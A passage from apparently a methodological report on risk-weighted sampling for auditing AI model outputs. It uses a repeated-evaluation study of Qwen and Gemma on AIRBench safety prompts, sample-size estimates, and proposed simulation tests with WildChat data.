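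The closest test is in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026). They had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answer each of 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times. They then trained a classifier on the results to predict which prompts were likely to fail, and ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer. A separate run of 150 answers per prompt showed which of these could fail.

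| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed in the longer run | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | 2.54 (2.30–2.81) | 1.87 (1.34–2.36) |

For Gemma, the standard formula implies that an auditor would need to rerun 78 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding one that can fail, but only 41 from the tenth that the classifier ranked riskiest. The classifier never trained on prompts with the same intent as those it scored. Choosing prompts by a poor risk factor could be worse than choosing at random. Choosing the longest prompts found 1.64 times as many failing prompts as random choice for Gemma, but only 0.82 times as many for Qwen.

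These ratios correspond to relative risks of about 3 and 2, well below the 10 in the worked audit. If high-risk outputs were 2.54 or 1.87 times as likely to be harmful as random ones, the high-risk sample would have to grow from 4,825 to about 13,100 or 17,800. Ratios may be higher in practice, because Broadwater and Broadwater had already removed the prompts that failed most readily, and they counted prompts that could fail, not harmful outputs. At Pinterest, risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6 to 11. On Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found a more than eightfold difference between the topics most and least likely to distort users' beliefs or choices, although that compares two extremes rather than a high-risk group with everything else.

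The smallest useful test could reuse the Gemma data, which contain 854,100 labelled answers, about 5,400 of them unsafe. The benchmark sorts its prompts into 314 intents, which could serve as clusters. A researcher would estimate each cluster's risk from the first five answers per prompt, use the formulas to plan all five designs, and then draw 2,000 simulated audits per design from the longer run. That would be enough to estimate each design's detection rate to within about one percentage point. Errors in the labels would hardly matter, because a test of sampling could treat the labels as true. At Gemma's harm rate of 0.63%, a random audit would need only about 475 answers.

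Such a test would show whether the formulas work when harm is spread unevenly over real clusters, but benchmark prompts are not user traffic. A second test could use prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues found that these prompts gave weaker but still informative forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the test would need about 100,000 answers to estimate the relative risk to within a factor of 1.5, and another 100,000 from which to draw the simulated audits. If the second 100,000 came from a newer version of the model, the test would also show how well old risk scores work after an update.
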